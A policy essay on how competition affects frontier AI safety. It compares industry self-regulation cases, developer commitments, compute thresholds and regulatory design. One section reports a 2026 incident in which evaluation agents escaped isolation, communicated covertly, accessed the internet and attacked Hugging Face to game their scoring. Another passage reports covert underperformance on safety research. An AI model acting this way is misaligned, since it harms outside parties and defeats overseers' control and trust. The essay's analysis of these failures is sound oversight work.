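Competition can lead a developer to skip safety testing it would otherwise do. Suppose two developers could each spend two more months testing a new model, which would cut the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. An accident would cost the company $5 billion, so the testing is worth $50 million to it. Waiting would cost a developer $300 million if its rival released on time, because customers would leave, but only $40 million if both had to wait. A developer that expects its rival to go ahead will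 skip the testing, although both would be better off if something made them wait.

Companies in other industries have faced similar choices, and researchers have studied what they did.

### The chemical industry's voluntary programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices. Companies were expected to keep reducing waste, for example, but the codes didn't specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

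King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They followed 3,606 American chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that the facilities had to report to the government. They weighted these emissions by toxicity and compared each facility's total with the level expected for its size and type of product.

Companies that joined Responsible Care polluted more than others in the same line of business, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter analysis that allowed for lasting differences between companies found no significant effect in either direction. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the program didn't help than that it did harm. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully advertise their progress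 even though non-members were improving at least as fast.

The study covers only toxic emissions, and members may have improved in other ways, such as preparing for accidents. But King and Lenox think some companies joined mainly to look better. Outsiders couldn't easily tell a member that worked hard from one that only signed the codes. One member of the association's board described its approach as gentle persuasion without tough enforcement.

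The association later became stricter. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to The Duke Chronicle (2002). King cites a government report that credits his research with Lenox for helping to improve the programme, in Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*.

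### Compulsory planning for toxic chemicals

In the 1990s, fourteen American states adopted rules somewhat like California's AI law. They required factories to study their use of toxic chemicals and write a plan for reducing the risk, but let each factory choose its own goals and methods. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared factories in these states with factories elsewhere, using data on just over 31,000 plants.

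Factories under the planning laws cut their toxic releases by 30% more than other factories did, according to Stavins and Miller's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, the final report of the project that funded this research. They were also more likely to prevent pollution at its source, for instance by using less of a chemical. Managers who have to look for waste may find savings they had overlooked, and yearly progress reports made it easier to compare factories.

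This is good evidence that a government can improve safety without specifying the result it wants. However, the 30% figure may overstate the improvement. Factories had to report a chemical only if they used more than a certain amount. A related study in Massachusetts found that up to 40% of the apparent fall in releases there may have come from factories that dropped just below that amount and stopped reporting. AI developers could similarly respond to a computing threshold by training a model just below it.

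Stavins and Miller also conclude that compulsory planning works best when effort reliably reduces the risk and the effort is easier to measure than the risk. A factory manager usually knows how to use less solvent, but AI developers know much less about which safety work makes a model safe, so the same kind of law may achieve less for AI.

### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear companies feared that another accident at any plant could shut down the whole industry, and later that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies' plants, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The institute shares the grades privately with the industry's chief executives, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance costs.

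The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than two by the early 1990s. The institute doesn't deserve all the credit, since the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident.

The Peach Bottom plant shows why the institute needed the government. The institute had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute then sent the owner's directors a severe criticism, and the company's two top executives soon left.

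King and Lenox point out several advantages the institute had over Responsible Care. It dealt with fewer companies, regulation limited the competition between them, and the commission could punish a company that ignored the institute. AI also has few leading developers, but they compete fiercely, and no American agency has comparable power over them.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

A powerful regulator isn't enough if it depends on the company for information. The FAA lets some Boeing employees certify parts of the company's aircraft on its behalf. This saves the government from hiring thousands of engineers, but these employees still work for Boeing.

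Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry because Airbus was winning large orders for a more efficient competing plane. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model, so it had a strong reason to present the MAX as almost identical to older 737s. But the MAX had new software that could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor.

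Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A 2020 investigation by the US House transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the plane's flight-control software activated by mistake, and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the responding Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA reported undue pressure. Congress later gave the FAA more control over who does this work and prohibited managers from interfering with it.

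### What separated success from failure

| | Responsible Care | State planning laws | Nuclear institute | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could a company stay out? | Yes | No | Not in practice | No |
| Who checked its work? | The company | The state and the public, through yearly reports | The institute, with staff from other plants | Largely Boeing employees |
| Who could punish it? | The trade association, which didn't | The state | Insurers and the regulator | The FAA, which lacked important information |
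| Result | No faster improvement than non-members | Releases fell 30% more | Far fewer unplanned shutdowns | Two crashes |

King and Lenox suggest that industry self-regulation needs "informed outsiders" who can impose penalties. The nuclear industry had such outsiders, but Responsible Care didn't. The FAA could impose penalties but lacked the information. Four cases can't prove King and Lenox's claim, especially since nuclear companies also faced less competition.

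A broader review supports it, though. In *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, Carrigan and Harrington (2015) found that some of the best evidence for voluntary programmes and disclosure comes from cases where governments combined them with ordinary rules. For example, the American oil industry's trade association had recommended a set of safety practices. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the government made these practices compulsory, then added independent audits and gave every worker the power to stop work in a dangerous situation.

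### How well AI developers keep their promises

By 2024, 16 companies had made voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The average for protecting models against theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, so some were probably doing more than they disclosed.

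Twenty companies, most of them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit in February 2025. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted only 12 companies that had published one.

Even the leading developers have fallen short on safety practices. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but didn't publish its safety documentation until about three weeks later. In its *AI Safety Index* that summer, the Future of Life Institute graded seven companies on a wider set of practices. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI as capable as people. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, and the grades depend partly on its graders' judgement, but they fit other evidence that safety practices vary a lot between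 developers.

These scores don't show why companies fell short. A company may break a promise because it is racing a competitor, because nobody inside the company was responsible for keeping it, or because it never took the promise seriously.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's February 2026 change is more informative because the company gave competition as a reason. According to PC Gamer, its original policy required it to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The new version replaced that requirement with the conditional promises described earlier.

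*Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the AI industry hadn't reached the agreement on risks that the company had hoped for. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, one executive said that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently said much the same about slowing down alone.

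Competition had affected the wording of safety policies before. Anthropic's October 2024 policy said the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Google DeepMind and OpenAI included similar provisions in their 2025 frameworks. OpenAI's provision requires it, among other conditions, to publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Under such provisions, the least careful company can still influence how careful the others are.

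Anthropic has also changed a security requirement shortly before it would have applied. On 14 May 2025, it adopted a version of its policy that no longer required its next level of security to stop certain insiders, such as employees working for a foreign government. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at that level. Stopping such insiders is very hard, so the old requirement may have been unrealistic. But when a company relaxes a requirement so soon before a release, outsiders can't easily tell whether it was fixing a mistake or making the release easier.

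In February 2026, Anthropic also added duties to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has sections on regular risk reports, a public safety roadmap and outside review. The company weakened its promise about what it would do in an emergency and strengthened its promises about what it would tell people. This still reduces protection unless somebody else can act on the information.

### Whether companies judge their own risks fairly

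Anthropic's new risk reports let outsiders check its judgement. METR reviewed the section on automated AI research in the first report, from February 2026. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected that Anthropic's argument missed the important possibility that AI could speed up research substantially, and add to the danger, long before it replaced all the researchers. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response.

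Anthropic said in its August report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it didn't believe AI had yet doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In November, METR concluded that the report had understated the acceleration.

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. METR estimates that Anthropic was moving at 2 times its earlier pace with AI's help and would have moved at 1.2 times that pace without it. This implies that AI was making Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than twice. Anthropic's statement may therefore have been literally true but too reassuring.

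In both reviews, METR thought Anthropic had paid too little attention to acceleration. Two reviews of one company are too few to establish a bias, but they suggest that outsiders can catch such problems if a company shows them enough of its data.

### Resignations and the companies' replies

Employees can see things that outside reviewers can't, and some have left in protest. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, resigned and wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

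More staff left publicly in 2026. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. The two may disagree less about the danger than about how to respond to it. By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*.

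Resignations are hard to interpret. People who leave angry speak up more than contented staff, and a few departures are weak evidence about companies with thousands of employees. But staff who stay often own shares and have reasons to keep quiet. Until Vox exposed the practice in 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

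Leike's and Robinson's criticisms deserve more weight than most because they did the work they were criticising. Their departures may weaken that work. Yoshua Bengio, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), urged others to leave too. If many do, the companies will have fewer people who would object to a dangerous release or might report one to California.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

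The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents tested OpenAI's safety engineering. OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model could attack computer systems. The internal model carried out most of the hack. OpenAI kept the agents in an isolated environment and turned off some of its usual safeguards to see everything the models could do.

Many of the test's tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The agents kept trying, and many looked for ways to cheat.

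OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system. These agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway. Greenblatt adds that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

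**What failed.** The isolation failed first, but OpenAI also missed several chances to stop the agents:

- In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent exchanging messages and getting forbidden access to the internet.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were running the same test. The staff on call advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut the service down and fixed the weaknesses they had found.
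- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. The next day, agents found a new way to communicate and got onto the internet again.

OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't know how significant the agents' communication was. Part of the company had the warning, but it didn't reach those leaders. Boeing had a similar problem with its simulator test, though nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI hid anything.

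Hugging Face discovered the attack and announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July it realised that they were probably responsible. By then, a week had passed since the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

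Besides the temporary pauses described earlier, OpenAI stopped all work with the research model and locked its files away. It put risky tests behind two separate layers of network controls, so that a single failure shouldn't let agents out. OpenAI believes its expanded monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but detecting an attack after studying it for weeks is easier than detecting the next one, and in September another model in training got limited internet access.

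The outside investigation can't establish whether these changes are adequate. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI limited them to questions about the agents' behaviour, which excluded its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's own mistakes therefore comes from OpenAI. The investigators also couldn't run the main model, and they had so much material that they had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse it. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents.

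Another risk of relying on AI for safety work is that a model may do worse work without disclosing it. In November, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra had done this on some safety research.

There is no published evidence that commercial pressure caused the July incident. OpenAI didn't intend to release the research model, and the tests were safety work. OpenAI resumed them after two days, which might suggest haste, or only that staff thought they had fixed the problem. The incident is better evidence that a well-funded developer can fail at safety even when it is trying.

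### Evidence that developers resist the pressure

Developers sometimes give up money or time for safety. Anthropic had an early version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the best-known AI company. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests, and released it in August. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could start fixing flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool.

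Of these cases, Anthropic's restraint in 2022 was probably the most expensive. Restricting Mythos Preview also had a cost, but it impressed large customers and governments. OpenAI's short delay cost the company little, and cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra even served its commercial interest. It is encouraging that competition gives developers a reason to make a model safer when customers can notice that it is unsafe. But customers can't see a small chance of a catastrophe, and most of the harm would fall on other people.

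Developers also publish embarrassing findings. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis on a security blog. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of these reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic was disclosing alarming information it could have withheld. Companies get credit for this openness in studies that score disclosure, but they tend to get worse news coverage, because a company that publishes its failures can look worse than one that hides them.

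Finally, competitors copy each other's safety practices. OpenAI published its first safety framework three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed five months later. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies could escape control. OpenAI announced its embedded evaluators a month after Anthropic.

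However, a company can adopt most of these practices, such as writing a framework, testing a competitor's model or admitting outside evaluators, without losing many customers. Anthropic's original promise to pause, by contrast, could have caused it to fall behind the frontier, and no leading competitor made the same promise without an escape clause.

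## Whether rules can fit risks that are poorly understood

Developers find it easiest to keep the safety promises that demand little of them, so lawmakers may have to impose the more demanding ones. A proportionate rule must serve its aim, be no heavier than necessary, and do enough good to justify its burden. Proportionality is hard to judge when nobody knows which models are dangerous.

### Why laws count calculations

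California, New York and the European Union all look at how much computation a developer used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes the advantages of this measure. Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. A developer can estimate the amount before training begins, when there is no model to test. Outsiders, such as the company that rents out the chips, could check the figure without learning trade secrets. Training with large amounts of computation is also expensive, so the rules mostly apply to companies that can afford to comply.

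Regulators still depend on figures that companies report, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The link between training and capability has also weakened.

Thresholds based on training computation can miss capable models, partly because models can compute for longer when they answer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ training calculations, California's threshold, in a model that answers straight away. A model that reasons at length or makes many attempts might need only 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU's threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) cautions that a model like GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its usual computation when answering, though developers are quickly getting better at this.

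Distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs, causes a different problem. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 10²⁷ calculations and uses its answers to train a small one with 5 × 10²⁴. If the law counts only the second number, the small model is below every threshold, even if it has learned much of what the large one can do. Erben and colleagues would by default count all computation that directly contributes to the released model's parameters. But a company that distils a competitor's model may not know how much computation went into it.

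The computation needed to train a model to a given ability also falls as algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ calculations today will take about 10²⁵ in two years and less than 4 × 10²⁴ in three.

Meanwhile, developers keep training larger models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that by April 2025 about 30 public models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and two with more than 10²⁶. They expected 103 to 306 models to have passed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 to have passed 10²⁶ (90% confidence intervals).

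A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more ordinary models, while dangerous abilities come to need so little computation that they fall below it. Raising the threshold helps with the first problem but makes the second worse, and lowering it does the reverse. *Small models, big threats* (2026) found that a threshold low enough to stop attacks with small models would disrupt a lot of normal business and academic work. The computation used in a single academic experiment could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content.

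Erben and colleagues would use the threshold only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. One way is to set it at a tenth of the largest training run so far, which Kumar and Manning expected to cover about 14 to 16 new models a year. This makes sense for spotting new hazards, which will probably appear first in the most capable models. It is much less suitable for known hazards, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen doesn't become safer when a competitor trains one ten times as large.

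### Other ways to choose whom to regulate

Every alternative has its own errors.

| Threshold based on | Covers unnecessarily | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Large models without dangerous abilities | Small, specialised or distilled models |
| Spending on AI research | Companies that spend heavily on harmless products | Organisations that copy a dangerous model cheaply |
| Revenue | Rich companies with ordinary models | Start-ups with strong models and few customers |
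| Number of users | Popular but weak models | Dangerous models that few people use |
| Tested capability | Models that do well on tests but couldn't do the harm in practice | Models that recognise tests, or whose dangers nobody tests for |

The biology model ESM3 shows how a model can fall outside several criteria at once. Its developer trained it with about 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the EU threshold. Because it is a specialist tool, it would probably also fall outside criteria based on user numbers or general ability. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could still designate it as a model with systemic risk, because the AI Act allows this for models below the threshold that have equivalent capabilities or impact.

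The number of users matters for other harms. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Commission, gives the example of bias, which does more damage the more people rely on a model.

Tested capability comes closest to measuring the danger. But nobody can run the tests until the model exists, so a regulator can't use them to decide which companies need strong security during training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI by performance, as systems no more than a year behind the best, but accepts that thresholds based on computation, spending or revenue are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. It suggests a law could use several thresholds and cover any system that crosses at least one. Expert officials could then quickly exempt the harmless systems.

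How much each kind of error matters depends on what the law requires of the companies it covers. Suppose ten models are dangerous. A broad threshold covers 40 models, including nine of the dangerous ones, and a narrow threshold covers 12, including six. A light duty to file a report costs $200,000 per model and prevents $5 million of expected harm for each dangerous model it covers. A heavy duty to undergo outside testing costs $10 million per model, including delays, and prevents $30 million of expected harm for each dangerous model.

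| | Broad threshold | Narrow threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Report | $37 million net benefit | $27.6 million net benefit |
| Outside testing | $130 million net loss | $60 million net benefit |

A broad threshold is better for light duties such as reporting and a narrow one for heavy duties such as testing, so a legislature that uses a single threshold will make either its light duties too narrow or its heavy duties too broad. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a different kind of double threshold, which would cover models above 10²⁶ calculations and also those above perhaps 10²⁴ if their developers had trained them to benefit from long reasoning.

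### Models used only inside the company

Even if a threshold identifies the right model, the law may not cover what the company does with it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines this problem in the EU's rules, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Models that companies use internally often have fewer safeguards and more access than public ones. They may be able to change the company's code or start training runs.

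The first of three gaps Kwon and Casper found is that it is often unclear whether a law applies. California and New York expect a large developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. The federal bill would nominally cover internal models, but its ban on non-compliant models would take effect only on release. In the EU, Kwon and Casper think the AI Act probably covers a model that a company uses internally, unless the company built it solely for scientific research. Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, reads the Act more narrowly and thinks internal research models and tests before release generally fall outside it. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that carried out most of the July 2026 hack, so if Huijts is right, the AI Act, the strictest of these laws, might not have applied to it.

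The second gap is that the laws rely on occasional assessments, while an internal model can change every day. For example, a company might assess a model in January, then spend February training it on the company's own code and connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be far more capable, but the company itself decides whether any one change was large enough to report. California and New York also require summaries every three months, but these could come too late.

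Finally, regulators don't know what information they lack about internal models. Customers, journalists and researchers notice problems with a public model, but they can't see an internal one. New York's register will list developers but not their internal models. The summaries that California and New York require don't include the underlying test results. The EU's detailed model reports are due only when a company puts a model on the market.

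Making companies report every change would be disproportionate, because most changes are harmless. Kwon and Casper describe two lighter options. Duties could start when a model does work the company relies on, gets access to sensitive systems or runs with reduced safeguards. This fits the risk well, but regulators would depend on the company to tell them when one of these things happened. Alternatively, duties could start once a model had used a certain amount of computation inside the company, which is easier to check but would also cover a lot of routine, safe work.

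They also argue that companies could extend the safeguards they already have for public models. This argument is good for security and record-keeping but weaker for training a model to refuse harmful requests, since safety researchers sometimes need a model that doesn't refuse in order to find out what it can do.

Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use and found that 15 rely on technology that major companies already operate. But that finding assumes that the company running the model cooperates. None of the 20 is adequate against a capable government that runs a model itself and wants to evade the rules.

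### What compliance costs

The frontier AI laws are so new that there is little good evidence on what they cost, but the EU has older forecasts for its high-risk duties. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a typical high-risk system, worth about €170,000, would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 to verify. A supporting study put the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000. The top figure is 6.6% of annual revenue for a company with €5 million in revenue and less than 0.002% for one with €20 billion.

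The main reason to expect a heavier burden on small firms is that costs like these hardly depend on a company's size. Suppose that full compliance with a frontier law took 50 employees at $500,000 each, or $25 million a year. That would add about 0.2% to the $12 billion a year that the leading developer in the earlier example spends on AI research, and more than 6% to the start-up's $400 million. California avoids most of this problem by exempting the start-up from the more expensive duties, but the start-up's model then gets less scrutiny even if it is just as dangerous.

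A law that only requires documents is cheap for a large developer, but one that can delay a release could cost it much more. If a new model would raise the leading developer's $20 billion annual revenue by a tenth, each month of delay would cost about $167 million. Estimates that cover only staff time will miss most of the difference in cost between the two kinds of law.

Compulsory audits would also require auditors, and *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that specialised organisations have only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety. They could probably cover basic audits for all the leading developers, but not the most thorough ones straight away. The paper also predicts that small start-ups might abandon a product if they couldn't manage even a basic audit, though nobody has measured this.

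With its 2026 amendments, the EU tried to reduce some of the burden by extending relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones and ending duplicate duties for machinery that contains AI, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. Removing a duplicate is an easy case, because the lighter rule protects people just as well. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real. In her view, the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the EU mainly bought itself time. She is right that postponing an excessive duty doesn't make it lighter, but the machinery change does remove duties.

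### How much evidence should come before a rule

If lawmakers don't know the size of a risk or the cost of a rule, they could wait to regulate until they do. In 2024 the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers called for AI policy based on evidence. They said a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies in response.

The argument is that a strict rule can do a lot of damage if it targets the wrong thing, so lawmakers need to know the marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to what people could already do without it. If a chatbot repeats instructions that anyone can find with a search engine, restricting the chatbot will achieve little, and making the dangerous materials harder to buy may work better. Evidence also helps governments choose between such options, and Bommasani's group wants them to produce it rather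 than wait for it, for example by encouraging tests before release, requiring more disclosure, and protecting outside researchers from lawsuits when they look for flaws in good faith.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply that the available evidence is a biased sample, partly because companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents could help an opponent in court. Some harms are much harder to measure than others, and there is no data on disasters that have not yet happened. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

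So a government that waits for proof may be waiting for companies that benefit from not providing it. Casper and colleagues think whether to wait depends on the type of rule. *Substantive* rules limit what a company may do, like a ban on a food ingredient. *Process* rules govern how a company goes about its work, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence.

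They list 15 such measures, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one as of February 2025. California and New York have since adopted several of them.

The two groups agree on more than the titles of their articles suggest. Both want disclosure, outside testing and incident reporting now, and both accept that stricter limits need stronger evidence. They differ more in emphasis. Bommasani's group worries about strict rules that miss their target, while Casper and colleagues worry that industry will use calls for evidence to delay all regulation. Neither group says exactly how much evidence should be enough to block a model. That depends largely on whether the harm would be irreversible, as the earlier example about waiting showed.

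Casper and colleagues are too quick to dismiss the burden of process rules. They call the risk of unnecessary paperwork practically negligible next to the large-scale dangers of AI, but they should compare it with the part of the danger that the paperwork would prevent, which could be small. Their list also includes outside risk assessments, which cost far more than filling in a form. They answer that leading developers have already promised to do the most burdensome things on the list, which is a good answer for OpenAI or Google DeepMind but not for a start-up.

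Waiting also makes regulation politically harder. Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, argues that American agencies put off regulating a new technology because they can't yet justify a rule in court, and that by the time they can, the industry has grown powerful enough to stop them. He gives fracking and e-cigarettes as examples. He proposes letting agencies temporarily restrict a technology while they run experiments on it, after which they must either write a proper rule or lift the restriction. But he acknowledges that randomised experiments might be impossible or unethical for catastrophic risks. AI companies are also already powerful, so the easiest time to impose such restrictions may have passed.

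### Rules that can change

Wansley's temporary restriction has an expiry date. Expiry dates force lawmakers to decide whether to renew a rule, but their decision may have nothing to do with evidence. Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 and extended them repeatedly. In March 2020 three lapsed because the two houses and the president couldn't agree. An AI safety law could lapse in the same way even if it was working, and companies that disliked it would only need to block its renewal. An expiry date is therefore safer for an emergency restriction, where the main worry is that officials will keep it too long, than for a basic duty such as reporting incidents.

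Lawmakers can also let an agency update a threshold, but the agency may not use this power. The AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold, which dates from 2023, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to change the threshold and dozens of models were about to exceed it, but the Commission hadn't committed to an update.

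Raising the line to 10²⁶, as some have proposed, wouldn't help for long. Kumar and Manning report that the computation used to train models grows four- to fivefold a year, so growth would offset a tenfold increase in about a year and a half. A line that moves automatically with the largest training run would avoid repeated political arguments. But companies would find it harder to plan, because a competitor's training run could change their duties, and they might not know how large that run was.

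It seems better to use a threshold that adjusts automatically for ordinary cases and let officials bring a dangerous small model under the rules or exempt a harmless large one. Officials would need enough expertise to use this added discretion well, and they would have to publish their reasons. Otherwise, the companies with the best lobbyists would get the exemptions.

Regulatory sandboxes let regulators learn before writing a general rule. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial under relaxed rules, not the isolated computing environment that AI developers also call a sandbox. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced the first in 2015, for companies with new financial technology. Each company tests its product on a limited number of customers for six months, while a case officer guides it through the rules.

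Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the regulatory sandbox*, studied how entering the sandbox affected companies' funding. The regulator had admitted 118 companies in five groups, so the researchers could compare those already in with those that would get in later. This makes it less likely that they were just measuring the regulator's skill at picking good companies. Companies that entered raised about 15% more capital, or roughly $700,000 more, over the next two years. A comparison with similar companies that never entered gave almost the same result.

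The effect was strongest in the first six months, which suggests that investors treated admission as a stamp of approval. It was larger for small and young companies, and smaller when the chief executive had a background in financial law. This is indirect evidence that unclear rules are a heavier burden for small firms, which have less legal expertise. The later published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), adds that the companies were more likely to survive and took out more patents.

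None of this shows that the products were safe. Investors care about profit and don't bear most of the losses if a product harms its customers, so a company with a risky but profitable product could raise a lot of money. Cornelli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was too early to evaluate the effects on consumers or financial stability. A study of safety would have to count things like complaints, customers' losses, and problems that the regulator found during the trial and made the company fix.

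The AI Act requires every EU country to set up a sandbox for AI, and the 2026 amendments moved the deadline to August 2027 (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). A sandbox could work well for a program that ranks job applicants. A regulator could let a company try it on 200 applicants, have people check every decision, and compensate anyone it treated unfairly.

Limiting the number of customers does much less to limit the harm from a frontier model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents with no customers attacked a company that had no part in the test. A regulator could still supervise trials of such models and excuse the developer from some paperwork, but it couldn't safely relax the rules on containment, security or monitoring.
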